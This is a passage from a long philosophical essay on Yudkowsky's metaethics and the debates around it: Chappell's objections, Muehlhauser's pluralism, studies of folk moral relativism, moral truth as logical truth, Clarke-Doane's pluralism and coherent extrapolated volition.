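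Defenders replied that real people understand their own values poorly. Bob might be wrong about what his function implies, and if he and Jane compute nearly the same function, an argument between them is worthwhile even if neither changes their mind. Chappell accepted that this explains many ordinary disputes, but he asked about two people who know every fact and all the logical consequences. Under Yudkowsky's theory, they can want different things but can't disagree about what is right.

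Another commenter accused Chappell of assuming his conclusion. Intelligent people disagree about abortion, the commenter argued, but this proves little because intelligent people are often wrong or confused, and Chappell had replaced "intelligent" with "omniscient" without explaining why omniscient people could still disagree. Nobody has observed such a dispute, but Chappell was making a claim about our concept of morality, supported by the same intuition that Horgan and Timmons relied on in the story of Moral Twin Earth. He was not predicting what omniscient people would do, since both sides expect people with different ultimate values to go on opposing each other.

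Chappell also needed to say what would make Bob or Jane wrong. He thought some desires were unreasonable in themselves, such as the desire to eat babies. A commenter imagined building an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon in digits a mile high, leaving out the 137th. If we tell it that the omission is arbitrary, it will ignore us, because listening would not get the numbers written. The commenter asked what use it was to call such an agent irrational. Chappell said that "irrational" expressed a distinctive kind of criticism, similar to "crazy" or "foolish", and that he could not help anyone who had no such concept. Parfit and Street reached a similar impasse over the man who does not care about pain on Tuesdays. Chappell has grounds for calling Bob or Jane wrong only if some reasons do not come from desires, in which case Yudkowsky's account is incomplete.

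Chappell next objected that the theory makes people infallible about their deepest values. If my word "right" gets its meaning from those values, I can know without investigation that they are right. Defenders again replied that people do not know what their deepest values are. One added that knowing these values are right, whatever they are, amounts only to knowing that one computes something. Chappell thought even this was too much to know without investigation.

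A slaveholder who somehow learns that no fact or argument would ever turn him against slavery ought to be able to wonder whether his values are bad through and through. On Chappell's reading of Yudkowsky, he cannot wonder this in his own moral vocabulary, because those values determine what he means by "bad". Yudkowsky can still say that slavery is wrong and that the man is a danger to others, but this does not give the man a way to ask himself the question. One commenter sympathetic to Yudkowsky admitted that he could and did ask whether even perfectly extrapolated human values were on the right track. He thought that allowing for this would mean retreating quite a bit from the theory.

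Chappell also said that in an adequately objective theory, preferences would play no part in fixing what "right" refers to. A defender answered that no such theory is possible, because information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents. Chappell thought this was a reason to become an error theorist. He compared saying that morality exists "as a computation" to saying that the tooth fairy exists as one's mother, when a child who finds out that her mother left the coin under her pillow has learned that there is no tooth fairy.

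His opponent replied that words often survive the loss of something people associated with them. "Write" now covers typing, and Jackson and Pettit had made the same point about atoms, which physicists once defined as unsplittable. Atoms seem a closer comparison than the fairy, because Yudkowsky's function is meant to keep nearly all our considered judgments about killing, slavery and kindness, whereas a mother has little in common with a fairy apart from the coin. But someone who thinks that moral claims must have authority over every rational being will side with Chappell, because the function lacks that authority.

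### Allowing more than one definition

Muehlhauser (2011), in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, proposed that philosophers stop looking for the one correct analysis of moral words. He compared moral disputes to the argument over whether a tree makes a sound if it falls where nobody can hear it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain, and people have nothing left to argue about once they have said which they mean.

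Muehlhauser imagines an "austere metaethicist" who treats moral questions in the same way. The neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism is better than a Northern European welfare state, defining "better" as tending to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. Given that definition, the metaethicist can answer that the evidence favours the welfare state. Railton could also get an answer to a question that used his own definition. The theologian William Lane Craig defines "ought" by the approval of a just and loving God, and the metaethicist, who does not believe in gods, tells him that his definition refers to nothing. A pluralist can therefore accept several definitions and still reject others.

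A commenter pointed out that people often change one another's minds about moral questions without defining "moral" or changing what they mean by it. Muehlhauser agreed that few speakers have a definition in mind, and he doubted that the definitions people state match what they mean. He therefore also described an "empathic metaethicist", who would help people work out what they were asking by studying the mental processes that produced the question. This approach returns to Yudkowsky's function, which Muehlhauser used to explain why Moore's question always seems open.

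Pluralism is therefore less of an alternative to Yudkowsky's theory than it appears. It helps when two people are using different definitions without realizing it, but not when someone has to choose between the definitions. If one economic policy is best in Harris's sense and another is best in Railton's, the austere metaethicist can tell a government both facts but not what to do. The visitor to Moral Twin Earth has the same problem, even if she knows everything about both kinds of rightness.

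### How much of the dispute is verbal

Muehlhauser thought that arguments about whether morality is objective often depend on what people mean by "objective". He distinguished moral facts that do not depend on minds, those that do not depend on the *opinions* of any sentient being, and those that do not depend on human opinions. Harris's morality is independent of opinion, because torturing Jews would not have increased well-being even if the Nazis had won the war and brainwashed everybody into approving of it. But it depends on minds, because it is about well-being. Craig's morality and one based on the preferences of Washoe, a chimpanzee, are independent only of human opinion.

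By these standards Yudkowsky's function comes out much like Harris's. It depends on minds because happiness counts, but it is mostly independent of opinion, except in so far as it includes the arguments that would sway people. Muehlhauser's distinctions do not cover the demand that morality bind every rational being, which caused much of the trouble. The three senses of "objective" from the beginning of the subject separate the parties better:

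| Sense of "objective" | Does Yudkowsky's "right" qualify? | Who relies on this sense |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-apt | Yes. An act either satisfies the function or does not. | Muehlhauser, when he says that pluralism is in one way a robust realism |
| Stance-independent | Yes, for the verdict on an act. No, if attitudes may not even fix what the word refers to. | Yudkowsky, for the verdict; Chappell, for the reference too |
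| Binding on every rational being | No. The paperclip maximiser makes no mistake of fact or logic. | The commenters who called Yudkowsky a relativist; Chappell, when he calls a desire to eat babies unreasonable |

The commenters who called Yudkowsky a relativist usually meant the last of these senses. One commenter on *No License To Be Human* said that most people apply the word "morality" only to arguments that would persuade a perfectly rational being with no starting assumptions. Since neither he nor Yudkowsky believed such arguments exist, he considered them both relativists. He recalled a priest in *The War of the Worlds* who tries to reason with the Martians because they too are rational beings and children of God. As the commenter understood Yudkowsky's theory, the Martians might agree that killing us was wrong and simply not care.

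In this part of the dispute, Yudkowsky and these critics agreed that no argument would move the Martians, that the pill would not make killing right as we now use the word, and that a mind with other values could use its own word just as consistently. They disagreed only about whether to call this combination relativism. In the strict sense, Yudkowsky is not a relativist about any given claim, because the claim a speaker makes by saying "killing is wrong" has the same truth-value whoever assesses it. Different speakers can, however, use the sentence to make different claims. A speaker who doesn't know the theory will hardly notice the difference between this and relativism, which is a good reason for Yudkowsky to have explained himself more carefully before rejecting the label.

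Chappell and Yudkowsky would still disagree if neither used the words "relative" and "objective". They give different answers to whether two fully informed people with different ultimate values can disagree about what is right, and whether everybody's deepest values might be mistaken. Yudkowsky's theory can allow some people's values to be bad by the standard of others, but it has no standard by which the values that define "right" could themselves be mistaken. Their disagreement depends on whether there are reasons that do not come from anyone's desires, and partly on what people mean by their moral words.

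### What people say about a race that loves pentagons

Both sides in 2010 claimed the support of common sense. Yudkowsky's critic thought that ordinary people believe in something transcendent that makes acts right and binds everyone. Yudkowsky thought they believe that it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water gourd, and that they start talking about transcendent things only after a lot of bad philosophy. Neither cited any evidence. Pölzler and Wright found that professional philosophers who claimed that ordinary people were objectivists had usually relied on introspection or on impressions of their students, if they gave any evidence at all. The claim matters because most metaethicists, according to Sarkissian's *Aspects of Folk Morality*, see making sense of ordinary moral practice as part of their job and assume that this practice treats morality as absolute.

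Early experiments seemed to confirm the assumption. Shaun Nichols reported in 2004 that about 78% of participants thought only one side could be right when two people disagreed about whether it is all right to hit people just because you feel like it. In a 2004 study by Wainryb and colleagues, all the five- and seven-year-olds and 94% of the nine-year-olds gave the same kind of answer about hitting and kicking.

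Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that participants in these experiments had pictured two people from their own society. Ask Americans whether January is a winter month, and they will say that anyone who denies it is wrong, until they remember Australia. So the researchers varied who was disagreeing. They told 223 students at Baruch College in New York about two acts. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passerby. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, and somebody else thinks it is permissible. Each student read about one of three people who might hold the second opinion:

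- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college.
- A Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon.
- A Pentar, from a race of extraterrestrials who have no interest in love or friendship and want mainly to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

Students then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two people must be wrong. A later experiment gave all three versions to each of 61 students at the College of Charleston. The average ratings were:

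| | Sam | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, one version each | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Charleston, all three versions | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The Charleston result suggests that students thought the difference was justified, because it remained when they saw the cases side by side. When people regard an influence on their judgment as a bias, it tends to disappear under that comparison. A sample of 151 students in Singapore showed the same general pattern more weakly, with the version a student read accounting for about 4% of the variation, compared with about 16% in New York.

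Sarkissian and colleagues also tested several other explanations. In a study with 118 students, they varied whether the killer and the stabber were American or Algerian. The ratings depended mainly on who was judging the act, not on who had done it. This does not fit Harman's relativism very well, since he made inner judgments depend on the attitudes of the person who acts.

Another 88 students, at Duke University, read about disagreements between a classmate and a Mamilon. Their average was 3.3 for disagreements about moral cases, such as a man who robs the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, and 5.5 for disagreements about facts, such as whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. So the students were not relativists about everything. In a last experiment, 90 Duke students judged either whether one of the beliefs must be incorrect or whether one person must lack good reason for his belief.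 For incorrect beliefs, the averages were 2.9 in moral cases and 4.7 in factual ones. The pattern reversed for lack of good reason, with averages of 4.4 in moral cases and 3.0 in factual ones, so students were not treating "wrong" as another word for "unreasonable".

Joshua Knobe, one of the researchers, offered an explanation in the National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010). He proposed that people are drawn to relativism to the extent that they open their minds to other perspectives, whether because of their age, their personality or a story they have just read.

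The basic effect seems to be real. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one replication, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, which found the same effect. But all the participants in the original experiments were students, and their answers varied widely within each group. An average of 4.4 on a seven-point scale could mean that the typical student was undecided about the Mamilon or that the group was sharply divided.

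It is less clear that the effect is relativism. The Pentars are much like the pebble sorters, and Yudkowsky would say that a Pentar who calls the killing of Horace's child "permissible" is probably talking about pentagons. If so, the Pentar and the classmate can both be right even though neither claim is relative to anything. A student who thought so would give a low rating and be counted as a relativist. Asking about "incorrect" beliefs does not help, because a belief about pentagons may also be correct. Other students may have thought that a Pentar could not really understand what killing a child means. Some researchers think the questions in most studies of this kind have such serious problems that the results reveal little about what ordinary people believe about objectivity.

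Sousa, Allard and Piazza (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, propose the narrower hypothesis that people are objectivists about harmful acts they perceive as unjust. When two parties disagree about such an act, people should think only the party who condemns it is correct. This hypothesis fits the ratings for Sam, but it can explain the ratings for the Pentars only if students did not take the disagreement at face value.

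Later research also casts doubt on the idea of a single ordinary view. Moss et al. (2025) say the evidence suggests that people's thinking about morality is pluralistic. The same person may treat one moral issue as objective and another as relative, and people disagree about which issues are which. Their answers also vary with social distance, as in the story of the Pentars, and with how much they think people agree about the issue. This gives some support to Muehlhauser's suspicion that people do not all mean the same thing by moral words, but people may instead share a meaning and have confused opinions about it, as they do about grammar.

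These findings weaken the claim that Yudkowsky departed from what everybody means by "right", because there may be no meaning that everybody shares. They also weaken Chappell's appeal to what people take for granted about disagreement, at least where the parties are very different. Neither claim can be tested properly with a question that doesn't distinguish between two ways of being right. It would be better to first ask whether the Pentar and the student mean the same thing by "permissible", and then ask only the students who say yes whether one of the two must be wrong.

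## 2012 onwards: moral truth as logical truth

Yudkowsky had compared moral judgment with arithmetic since 2008. In December 2012, in *By Which It May Be Judged*, he turned the comparison into a claim about what kind of truth a moral truth is. He argued that every true statement is true because of physics, logic, or both. "There are two apples in this heap" is a physical truth, and "2 × 3 = 6" is a logical one. If a table holds a heap of two apples and a heap of three, the product of the two numbers is 6. This depends on both the apples and the arithmetic, although the 6 is not itself a physical object on the table.

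Yudkowsky was answering a speech in Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, where Death challenges Susan to grind the universe to powder and show him one atom of justice. Death concludes that justice is a lie people need to believe. Yudkowsky thinks Susan should have replied that when we judge the universe, we compare it with something that isn't part of it, as we do when we say that the product is 6.

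### Three people and a pie

Zaire, Yancy and Xannon find a pie at the same moment, in a place nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, and Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks it is fair to give equal weight to everyone's ideas of fairness.

Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. He says that when nobody has baked the pie or has any other special claim to it, fairness means dividing it equally. The physical facts, one pie and three people, are the input, and the function returns a third for each person even if Zaire runs off with the pie.

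Zaire might complain that Yudkowsky wins only by defining "fair" to suit himself. Yudkowsky replies that every conversation needs something like axioms to establish its subject. A mathematician who states as an axiom that no two numbers have the same successor is clarifying that she means 0, 1, 2 and so on, rather than ordering anyone to accept an unproved claim. Similarly, the idea that fairness has to do with equal division establishes the subject when people discuss how to divide the pie fairly.

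He rejects Xannon's definition as circular. "Fairness is whatever everyone thinks is fair" tells us no more than "fzeem is whatever everyone thinks is fzeem". This would be a decisive objection if all three people thought as Xannon does. But Yancy has an independent opinion, and so does Zaire if he calls it fair that he should have everything. Suppose Xannon averages the three opinions, and *x* is the division that results:

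*x* = (Zaire's division + Yancy's division + *x*) / 3

The only solution is the division halfway between Zaire's and Yancy's, which gives Zaire two-thirds of the pie and the others a sixth each. This rewards Zaire's greed, which is a good reason to call it unfair. But that is a moral reason, and Xannon's rule is as definite as Yancy's.

In more complicated cases, Yudkowsky says, a dispute about fairness may come from any of three sources:

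- *A mistake in applying the function.* Suppose there is only enough pie to keep one of the three alive. Someone may conclude from her idea of equity that they should still cut it into thirds, when the idea really implies that they should draw lots.
- *A false belief about the situation.* Someone may think there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and so does not count.
- *Different functions under one word.* People may attach "fair" to different functions. They then want different things, but they are not disagreeing about a common subject.

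It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. The person who would cut the pie into thirds during a famine may be misapplying a principle of equal chances or correctly applying a cruder principle of equal pieces. The mistake about Zaire also involves two questions: whether he has experiences, which is about the world, and whether a being without experiences has any claim to the pie, which depends on the function.

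### The stone tablet

Many people feel that a function is not enough, and that real moral truth would have to be written somewhere outside us, as if on a great stone tablet. Yudkowsky argues that our own intuitions rule the tablet out. He starts from the *Euthyphro* objection that God's saying so could not make torture good, and extends it to everything physical. His argument has roughly these steps:

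1. If some physical thing settled what is right, changing that thing could change what is right.
2. No change to any physical thing could make it right to slaughter babies.
3. So no physical thing settles what is right.
4. Whatever physics does not settle, logic does.
5. So logic settles what is right.

The second step is about moral standards rather than particular acts. Physical changes often alter which acts are right, since pressing a button may save a child today and kill one tomorrow. Yudkowsky's example of a standard concerns killing babies when nothing good comes of it. He adds that we recognise a logical truth by being unable to picture a coherent world in which it is false.

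Water shows what is wrong with this test. If "water" is a rigid word, nobody can describe a possible world in which water is not H2O, partly because of the way we use the word. Yet water is a physical substance, and chemists had to discover what it was made of.

A believer in the tablet can use the same idea. Suppose the tablet exists, and "right" rigidly names the kinds of act that it actually lists. If a vandal recarved it to recommend murder, murder would still not be right, because the word would still name the kinds of act on the original list. The tablet would have settled what "right" refers to, even though changing the tablet would not change what is right, so the first step would be false. Yudkowsky's argument works against people who think that "right" means whatever the tablet says at the time. But he himself holds that human brains pick out the function and that changing them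 would not change what is right, so he can hardly object if the tablet's defenders say the same about the tablet.

The aliens who approve of eating babies could also use the argument, since they cannot imagine a physical change that would make their standard condemn eating babies. This suggests that the second step is true because speakers hold their own standard fixed when describing imaginary worlds. A follower of Moore could accept the first three steps but reject the fourth, since he thinks goodness is neither physical nor logical.

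### Chappell's correction

Yudkowsky used a paragraph of the essay to deny that his theory relied on rigid designation, because philosophers had so often told him that it did. He took them to mean that the sound "fair" is tied to equal division, so that anyone who uses it differently makes a mistake. He answered that a person who thinks of Euclid's geometry on hearing the word "numbers" has attached the sound to a different logical object and has not said anything false.

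This is a misunderstanding of the term. "George Washington", as we use the name, would still be rigid even if people in another country gave it to their dogs.

Chappell explained in the comments that he had used the idea only to show how desires could determine what "right" refers to without being part of what morality is about.

Yudkowsky said this sounded good to him but wanted a way to say it without the word "reference". He thought that if the world contains only physics and logic, reference must reduce to one or both of them. He preferred to ask how moral concepts came to have the power to move us.

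An account of how killing came to repel people may not answer Chappell's question of why "wrong" names one function rather than a slightly different one that would repel them almost as much. Yudkowsky also needs an answer, because when he says that two people have attached "fair" to different functions, he assumes that something determines which function each of them means.

### Why Clippy does not think paperclips are better

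To explain how a feeling can be about something logical, Yudkowsky considers the pleasure he takes in an elegant proof. The pleasure occurs in his brain, but he thinks it responds to something real, such as the proof's being unusually short or general. If someone rewired his brain so that proofs with many vowels gave him the feeling, those proofs would not become elegant. He thinks the feeling would be about vowels, and would even feel different. He admits that his sense of elegance depends partly on the mathematics he already knows, since a proof can be *unexpectedly* short only to someone who expected a longer one. Elegance therefore seems to take a person as one of its inputs, which is not supposed to be true of "right" as he uses the word.

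Yudkowsky then turns to the paperclip maximiser, which he calls Clippy. He denies that Clippy thinks anything is *better*, though it is natural to say that Clippy thinks paperclips are better than lives, that we think the opposite, and that one of us must be wrong. On his view, "better" names the ordering that human brains compute, which puts life and consciousness above paperclips. Clippy computes a different ordering, with paperclips at the top. Both orderings can be correct, just as 5 comes after 3 by size but before it alphabetically.

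Yudkowsky thinks that we are justified in keeping our ordering and that Clippy's goal is arbitrary. "Justified" and "arbitrary" name human functions too, and by those functions nothing justifies filling the universe with paperclips. Clippy's complaint that saving lives is "unclipperiffic" is about a different property, so it doesn't show that we are arbitrary. If someone still worries that life is not *really* better, Yudkowsky asks what would make that claim true. He says that moral judgment is logic "all the way down" because he expects any answer to supply yet another ordering.

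Treating moral truths as logical truths would not stop Clippy, because logical facts affect the world only where something computes them. Clippy, like a pocket calculator, does not compute the fact that life is better.

Yudkowsky also claims that if someone reprogrammed a woman to count paperclips, counting them would not feel to her like doing what is right. A reader asked how he knew, since this would depend on what the programmers changed. They might leave her guilt, pride and indignation intact and change only what triggers them. She would then feel guilty about wasting wire, and this might feel to her just like having a conscience. It would still be true in our language that life is better than paperclips. But she would be using her word "right" much as the people of Moral Twin Earth use theirs, and it would be harder to insist that she was merely talking about something else.

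### Whether moral reasoning is anything like proof

Later that month Wei Dai (2012), in *Morality Isn’t Logical*, objected that moral reasoning is closer to literary criticism than to mathematics. Mathematicians can reliably check a proof, and if their axioms are consistent, they need not worry that somebody will later prove the opposite. But people regularly use moral arguments to reverse the conclusions of other moral arguments. Dai thought that someone reasoning about fairness might be on a random walk between conclusions. They might have reached a different conclusion if they had met the arguments in a different order or been in a different mood.

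Dai accepted that one could describe a person's moral thinking as an algorithm and use logic to study it. But the same is true of that person's thinking about novels, so this would not make morality logical in any interesting sense.

One commenter replied that by "logical" Yudkowsky mostly meant *abstract*. Fairness is not located anywhere, and neither is difficulty or the legal system of Switzerland. The commenter divided Yudkowsky's view into three claims:

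- We can give moral words precise meanings that improve on everyday usage without departing far from it, as a biologist might define "dog" by its genes.
- Moral words with these meanings commit us only to the ordinary objects of physics, logic and mathematics.
- It is useful to go on talking in moral terms, as long as we use them in this way.

Yudkowsky liked this division, and Dai said that if he granted the first claim, he could not think of an objection to the other two. But another reader pointed out that Brandt, Railton and Jackson could accept all three. A philosopher can therefore accept them without thinking that moral truths are logical truths.

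Yudkowsky also wanted to say that moral discourse uses axioms to narrow down a range of possible models. He admitted he could not state the axioms. His own moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes other people share, and he does not derive them from anything. He claimed only that these reasons have an exact description and that any idealised version of them would have one too.

Dai thought this was either too weak or too strong. If it means that some algorithm describes our moral thinking, it applies to every subject. If it means that our reasons amount to a consistent set of axioms, nobody can know that yet. He also asked how moral arguments and implicit reasons lead to a final ranking of outcomes, since Yudkowsky had mentioned all three but not the procedure that connects them.

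Another reader illustrated the danger of reasoning strictly with loose words, using a well-known joke proof that every whole number is interesting: if some were not, the smallest uninteresting number would be interesting for that reason. Each step looks rigorous, but "interesting" has no exact meaning, and the reader suspected that moral words could mislead us in the same way.

Dai's critics answered that it may still be possible to reason carefully about a subject that people have so far treated carelessly. The Pythagoreans had no rigorous definition of number and argued over whether irrational numbers exist, but later mathematicians made their ideas precise. Dai replied that he had claimed only that nobody yet knew how to reason carefully about morality, and that it might be impossible. He was more hopeful about decision theory, because he expected the right theory to be simple and therefore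 easier to find. If human values are complex, people looking for a precise morality have no similar guide.

The best reply to Dai compares morality to a number written on a note in a closed box. We can know that the note has a number on it without knowing which number, and likewise someone may know what kind of thing morality is without being able to say what is right. But this assumes that there is only one number on the note. If a person's conclusions depend on the order in which they hear arguments, that order is one of the function's inputs, and Yudkowsky would have to say which order counts.

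### Where the axioms come from

In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, Massimo Pigliucci (2013), a philosopher at the City University of New York, accepted Yudkowsky's treatment of the pie and his claim that no physical change could make it right to slaughter babies. He also regards moral reasoning as applied logic. But he pointed out that logic has to start from axioms, and that neither logic nor physics can establish that life is better than paperclips. He thought Yudkowsky had assumed this without saying so. In Pigliucci's view, the assumption comes from biology. He agreed with Aristotle that morality makes sense for social animals with certain needs, and concluded that its axioms come from human nature rather than from logic.

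Ian Pollock, a contributor to the same blog, suspected that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than it seemed. He suggested that Yudkowsky could say biology explains why we care about this logical function rather than the one that counts paperclips. Pigliucci answered that nobody could coherently say this after claiming that morality is entirely a matter of logic.

Pollock seems to be right. The history of arithmetic explains why people took an interest in prime numbers, but it isn't part of any proof that 13 is prime. If facts about human nature were premises in moral arguments, changing human nature could change the conclusions. The pill that makes everyone want to kill is a physical way of changing human nature. So Pigliucci can't easily hold both that biology supplies the axioms and that no physical change could make slaughtering babies right, unless biology only explains why we have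 those axioms.

Pigliucci was also unimpressed by Dai, saying that people's ability to challenge one another's moral arguments proves little, since people also deny climate change. But Dai's complaint was that moral philosophers have no agreed way of checking an argument, whereas climate scientists have ways of checking their claims. Pigliucci's stronger point was that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, which does not offer mathematical proof either.

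He thought Less Wrong's writers were fixated on algorithms because they tended to believe that human minds might one day be uploaded into computers. He also complained that calling every step-by-step procedure an algorithm added only a false air of rigour. Pollock defended the habit by pointing out that anyone who tries to turn "the greatest good for the greatest number" into a procedure has to decide whether it means the average good or the total. Thinking in algorithms does help in this way, but Pollock also claimed that any rule for evaluating states of the world must be expressible as an algorithm. That is false, because Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, even though each case has a definite answer. So moral questions could have definite answers even if Yudkowsky were wrong to think that a brain or a machine could compute rightness.

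### Many geometries, but only one thing to do

Even if biology merely explains our choice of axioms, which would satisfy Pigliucci, other minds may start from different axioms and reason just as well. Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, has worked out what would follow if morality resembled mathematics in this respect.

Clarke-Doane begins *Objectivity and Evaluation* with Euclid's parallel postulate, according to which two straight lines eventually meet if they cross a third and the interior angles on one side add up to less than 180°. The postulate holds in Euclid's geometry but not in hyperbolic geometry. Whether it is true of physical space presumably depends on what the world is like. In pure mathematics, though, each geometry is true of its own kind of line, so the only thing left to find out is which kind we were talking about.

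Clarke-Doane calls this sort of view *pluralism*. A pluralist about sets thinks there are many set-like things, only some of which obey a disputed axiom. (Dai's example of a question that people may never be able to reason about carefully was "Which sets really exist?") Pluralism helps with a problem that Paul Benacerraf raised in 1973. Sets do not cause anything, so it is hard to see how our beliefs about them could be reliably true. Clarke-Doane's *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation* quotes JC Beall's summary of the pluralist's solution, which is to make the target bigger if you have trouble hitting it. Dogramaci's reply to Street, that communities with different moral concepts could all be mostly right, uses the same strategy.

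Clarke-Doane counts Jackson as a pluralist about morality, whether or not Jackson realised it. The properties that Jackson identifies with fairness and rightness do not depend on minds, but neither do a great many similar properties. Yudkowsky's function and Clippy's do not depend on minds either, and there are a great many other functions like them.

Yudkowsky usually chooses his examples from arithmetic rather than geometry, but this does not help him here. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, does make an exception for arithmetic. A computer could search for a proof that 0 = 1 from the usual axioms for whole numbers, and if there were no single truth about whole numbers, there would be no single truth about whether the search would ever succeed. The exception guarantees that a fully specified calculation has a definite answer. But Clippy's calculations have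 definite answers too, so the exception does not settle which calculation to act on.

In geometry, someone who knows that the parallel postulate holds for Euclidean lines and fails for hyperbolic ones has no geometrical question left. In ethics, a question remains. Suppose we know that we ought to kill one person to save five, but also that we *ought\** not to, where "ought\*" is a rival concept that serves just as well for praising and blaming people. Even if an expert who knew everything about language told us which concept our word "ought" expresses, we would still have to decide whether to kill the person. Clarke-Doane concludes that no facts, not even moral ones, settle what to do.

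He supports this with a rule of logic: if a conclusion follows from one premise, it still follows when we add another. So if knowing what we ought to do settled what to do, it would still settle it after we learned what we ought\* to do. He thinks it plainly would not. This step is doubtful because the rule applies to proofs, and decisions are not much like proofs. Knowing that a shop is open may settle whether to go there. News of a fire on the road can then reopen the question, but that doesn't show it was never settled.

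Yudkowsky would probably ask what "what to do" means if not "what we should do", and would expect the answer to be one more ordering. Clarke-Doane agrees that any *fact* offered as the answer would have rivals, but he thinks we settle the remaining question by forming an intention, because it isn't a question of fact. There can be many truths about what we ought, ought\* and ought\*\* to do, but we can do only one thing. This view is close to expressivism, though it allows that moral sentences may describe the world.

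Some philosophers hope to rank the rival concepts by how well they fit the basic structure of reality. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, rejects this approach with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and the foods one community calls tasty all contain a particular chemical element. That community's word refers to a more fundamental property, but nobody would infer that the community has better taste.

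Sarah McGrath, one of the philosophers Clarke-Doane was answering in 2024, objected that some facts do settle this kind of question, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Clarke-Doane replied that in some logical systems a sentence can be both true and false, and "P" and "if P then Q" do not always guarantee Q. Someone who knows what follows in ordinary logic and in one of these systems still has to decide whether to draw the conclusion, much like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise. This reply makes the difficulty less damaging to Yudkowsky, because if no fact can make us draw even a valid inference, then moral truths are like all other truths in leaving the decision to us.

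Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, doubts that the existence of rival concepts is enough to create a problem. Suppose we define "ought+" so that you ought+ to do whatever you ought to do, except help someone across the street on a Thursday. This property exists, but nobody deciding whether to help a pedestrian on a Thursday needs to worry about it. Eklund also points out that the existence of ought\* does not make the two opposing opinions about what we *ought* to do equally correct, because at most one of them is true. A pluralist who thinks the rivals create a problem has to show that they resemble "ought" in some important way that "ought+" does not.

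Clippy's ordering seems to be a harmless rival for human beings, because we can calculate what would produce the most paperclips and feel no pull to do it. Clarke-Doane gives another reason not to worry. In his example, a man deciding whether to help a drowning child needs to know that she is drowning and that he can reach her, but he does not also need to know that helping would be *good*. Yudkowsky had said much the same about pulling a child off the train tracks. Someone who acts for the child's sake is not choosing between a function called "right" and Clippy's.

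A rival idea of fairness is harder to dismiss when we also care about what it values. A woman may care both about dividing things equally and about giving the most to whoever needs it most, and each concern may come with its own consistent idea of fairness. If Xannon is starving and the other two have just eaten, she can work out what both ideas imply about the pie without making any mistake, but she still has to choose between them when she cuts it.

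## Since 2012: whether human values would agree after full reflection

A woman dividing a pie may care about both equal shares and need, and hope that she won't always have to choose between them. If she knew more and thought for longer, she might settle on one idea of fairness or combine the two into a third. Yudkowsky's theory relies on a similar hope. The function he describes includes the arguments that would sway a person, so what she means by "right" depends partly on where those arguments would lead her.

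She and her neighbour might settle on different values, and would then use "right" for different functions, as Chappell's Bob and Jane do. Or her own thinking might never settle, and then her word "right" may not refer to any function. Smith had said that there are no moral facts unless fully rational agents would agree, while Jackson and Pettit were willing to accept several moralities if they had to.

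### A wish that humanity might share

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting people to agree is evolutionary. A complicated organ, such as an eye, depends on many genes that work only in combination. A gene that needs ten others is useless to a child who inherits only three of them, so natural selection cannot build such an organ unless nearly everyone in the species already has most of the genes. He thinks the same is true of complicated mental machinery, so it should be much alike in all humans. He also warned readers to be very careful about blaming a moral disagreement on fundamentally different values, since a missing fact or argument could also cause it.

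This is a good reason to expect shared machinery, but the same machinery can produce different results. Nearly all children are born able to learn a language, yet some grow up speaking Finnish and others Tamil, and reflection would not lead them to speak the same one. Natural selection can also maintain differences in people's motives. One reader of Yudkowsky's work mentioned an estimate that about 1% of people are psychopaths, and evidence that psychopathy may be a stable evolutionary strategy rather than a malfunction.

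The hope of agreement was already part of a proposal Yudkowsky made in 2004, four years before he set out his metaethics. He suggested that people give a very powerful AI the goal of carrying out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, quote his definition, which he described as poetic. It has three parts:

- *Improvement.* The AI works out what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if we "had grown up farther together".
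- *Agreement.* It relies on the results where they converge, and where people's wishes support one another instead of interfering.
- *Method.* It extrapolates and interprets our wishes in the way that we wish it to.

The definition does not assume that everyone would agree about everything, and Yudkowsky did not want the AI to count votes. He wrote that a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be outweighed by a strong and clear one held by 10%. Defenders sometimes cite these provisions against critics who accuse him of expecting universal agreement. But the provisions cover how the AI should act when people's wishes conflict, which can mean leaving a matter alone. They don't explain what "wrong" means when people disagree, and somebody who asks whether abortion is wrong expects the question to have an answer.

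Muehlhauser and Helm consider the words about growing up together especially open to challenge. Children from two families who grow up in one village come to share many opinions, partly because they learn from one another and partly because other villagers punish dissent. If the imagined upbringing includes such pressure to conform, people will agree whether or not their original values had much in common. To exclude it, Yudkowsky would have to say which influences are legitimate, and people disagree about that too.

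### The argument for convergence that is missing

After reading *By Which It May Be Judged*, Muehlhauser said he was still confused by Yudkowsky's metaethics. He thought Yudkowsky had shown that something like moral realism was *possible* in a world made only of physical things. But Yudkowsky also seemed to believe it was true. Muehlhauser thought it could be true only if people's values converged strongly as they learned more and resolved their contradictions, and he could not find an argument that they would.

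A reader replied by spelling out the assumption that if a society that practises torture and human sacrifice gained our wealth and knowledge, its morality would slowly become more like ours, even without outside pressure, while ours would not become more like theirs. The reader called this an empirical question, which seems right and makes the lack of evidence more serious. Yudkowsky had argued at length that minds *in general* need not agree, so any agreement among humans has to come from something particular about them.

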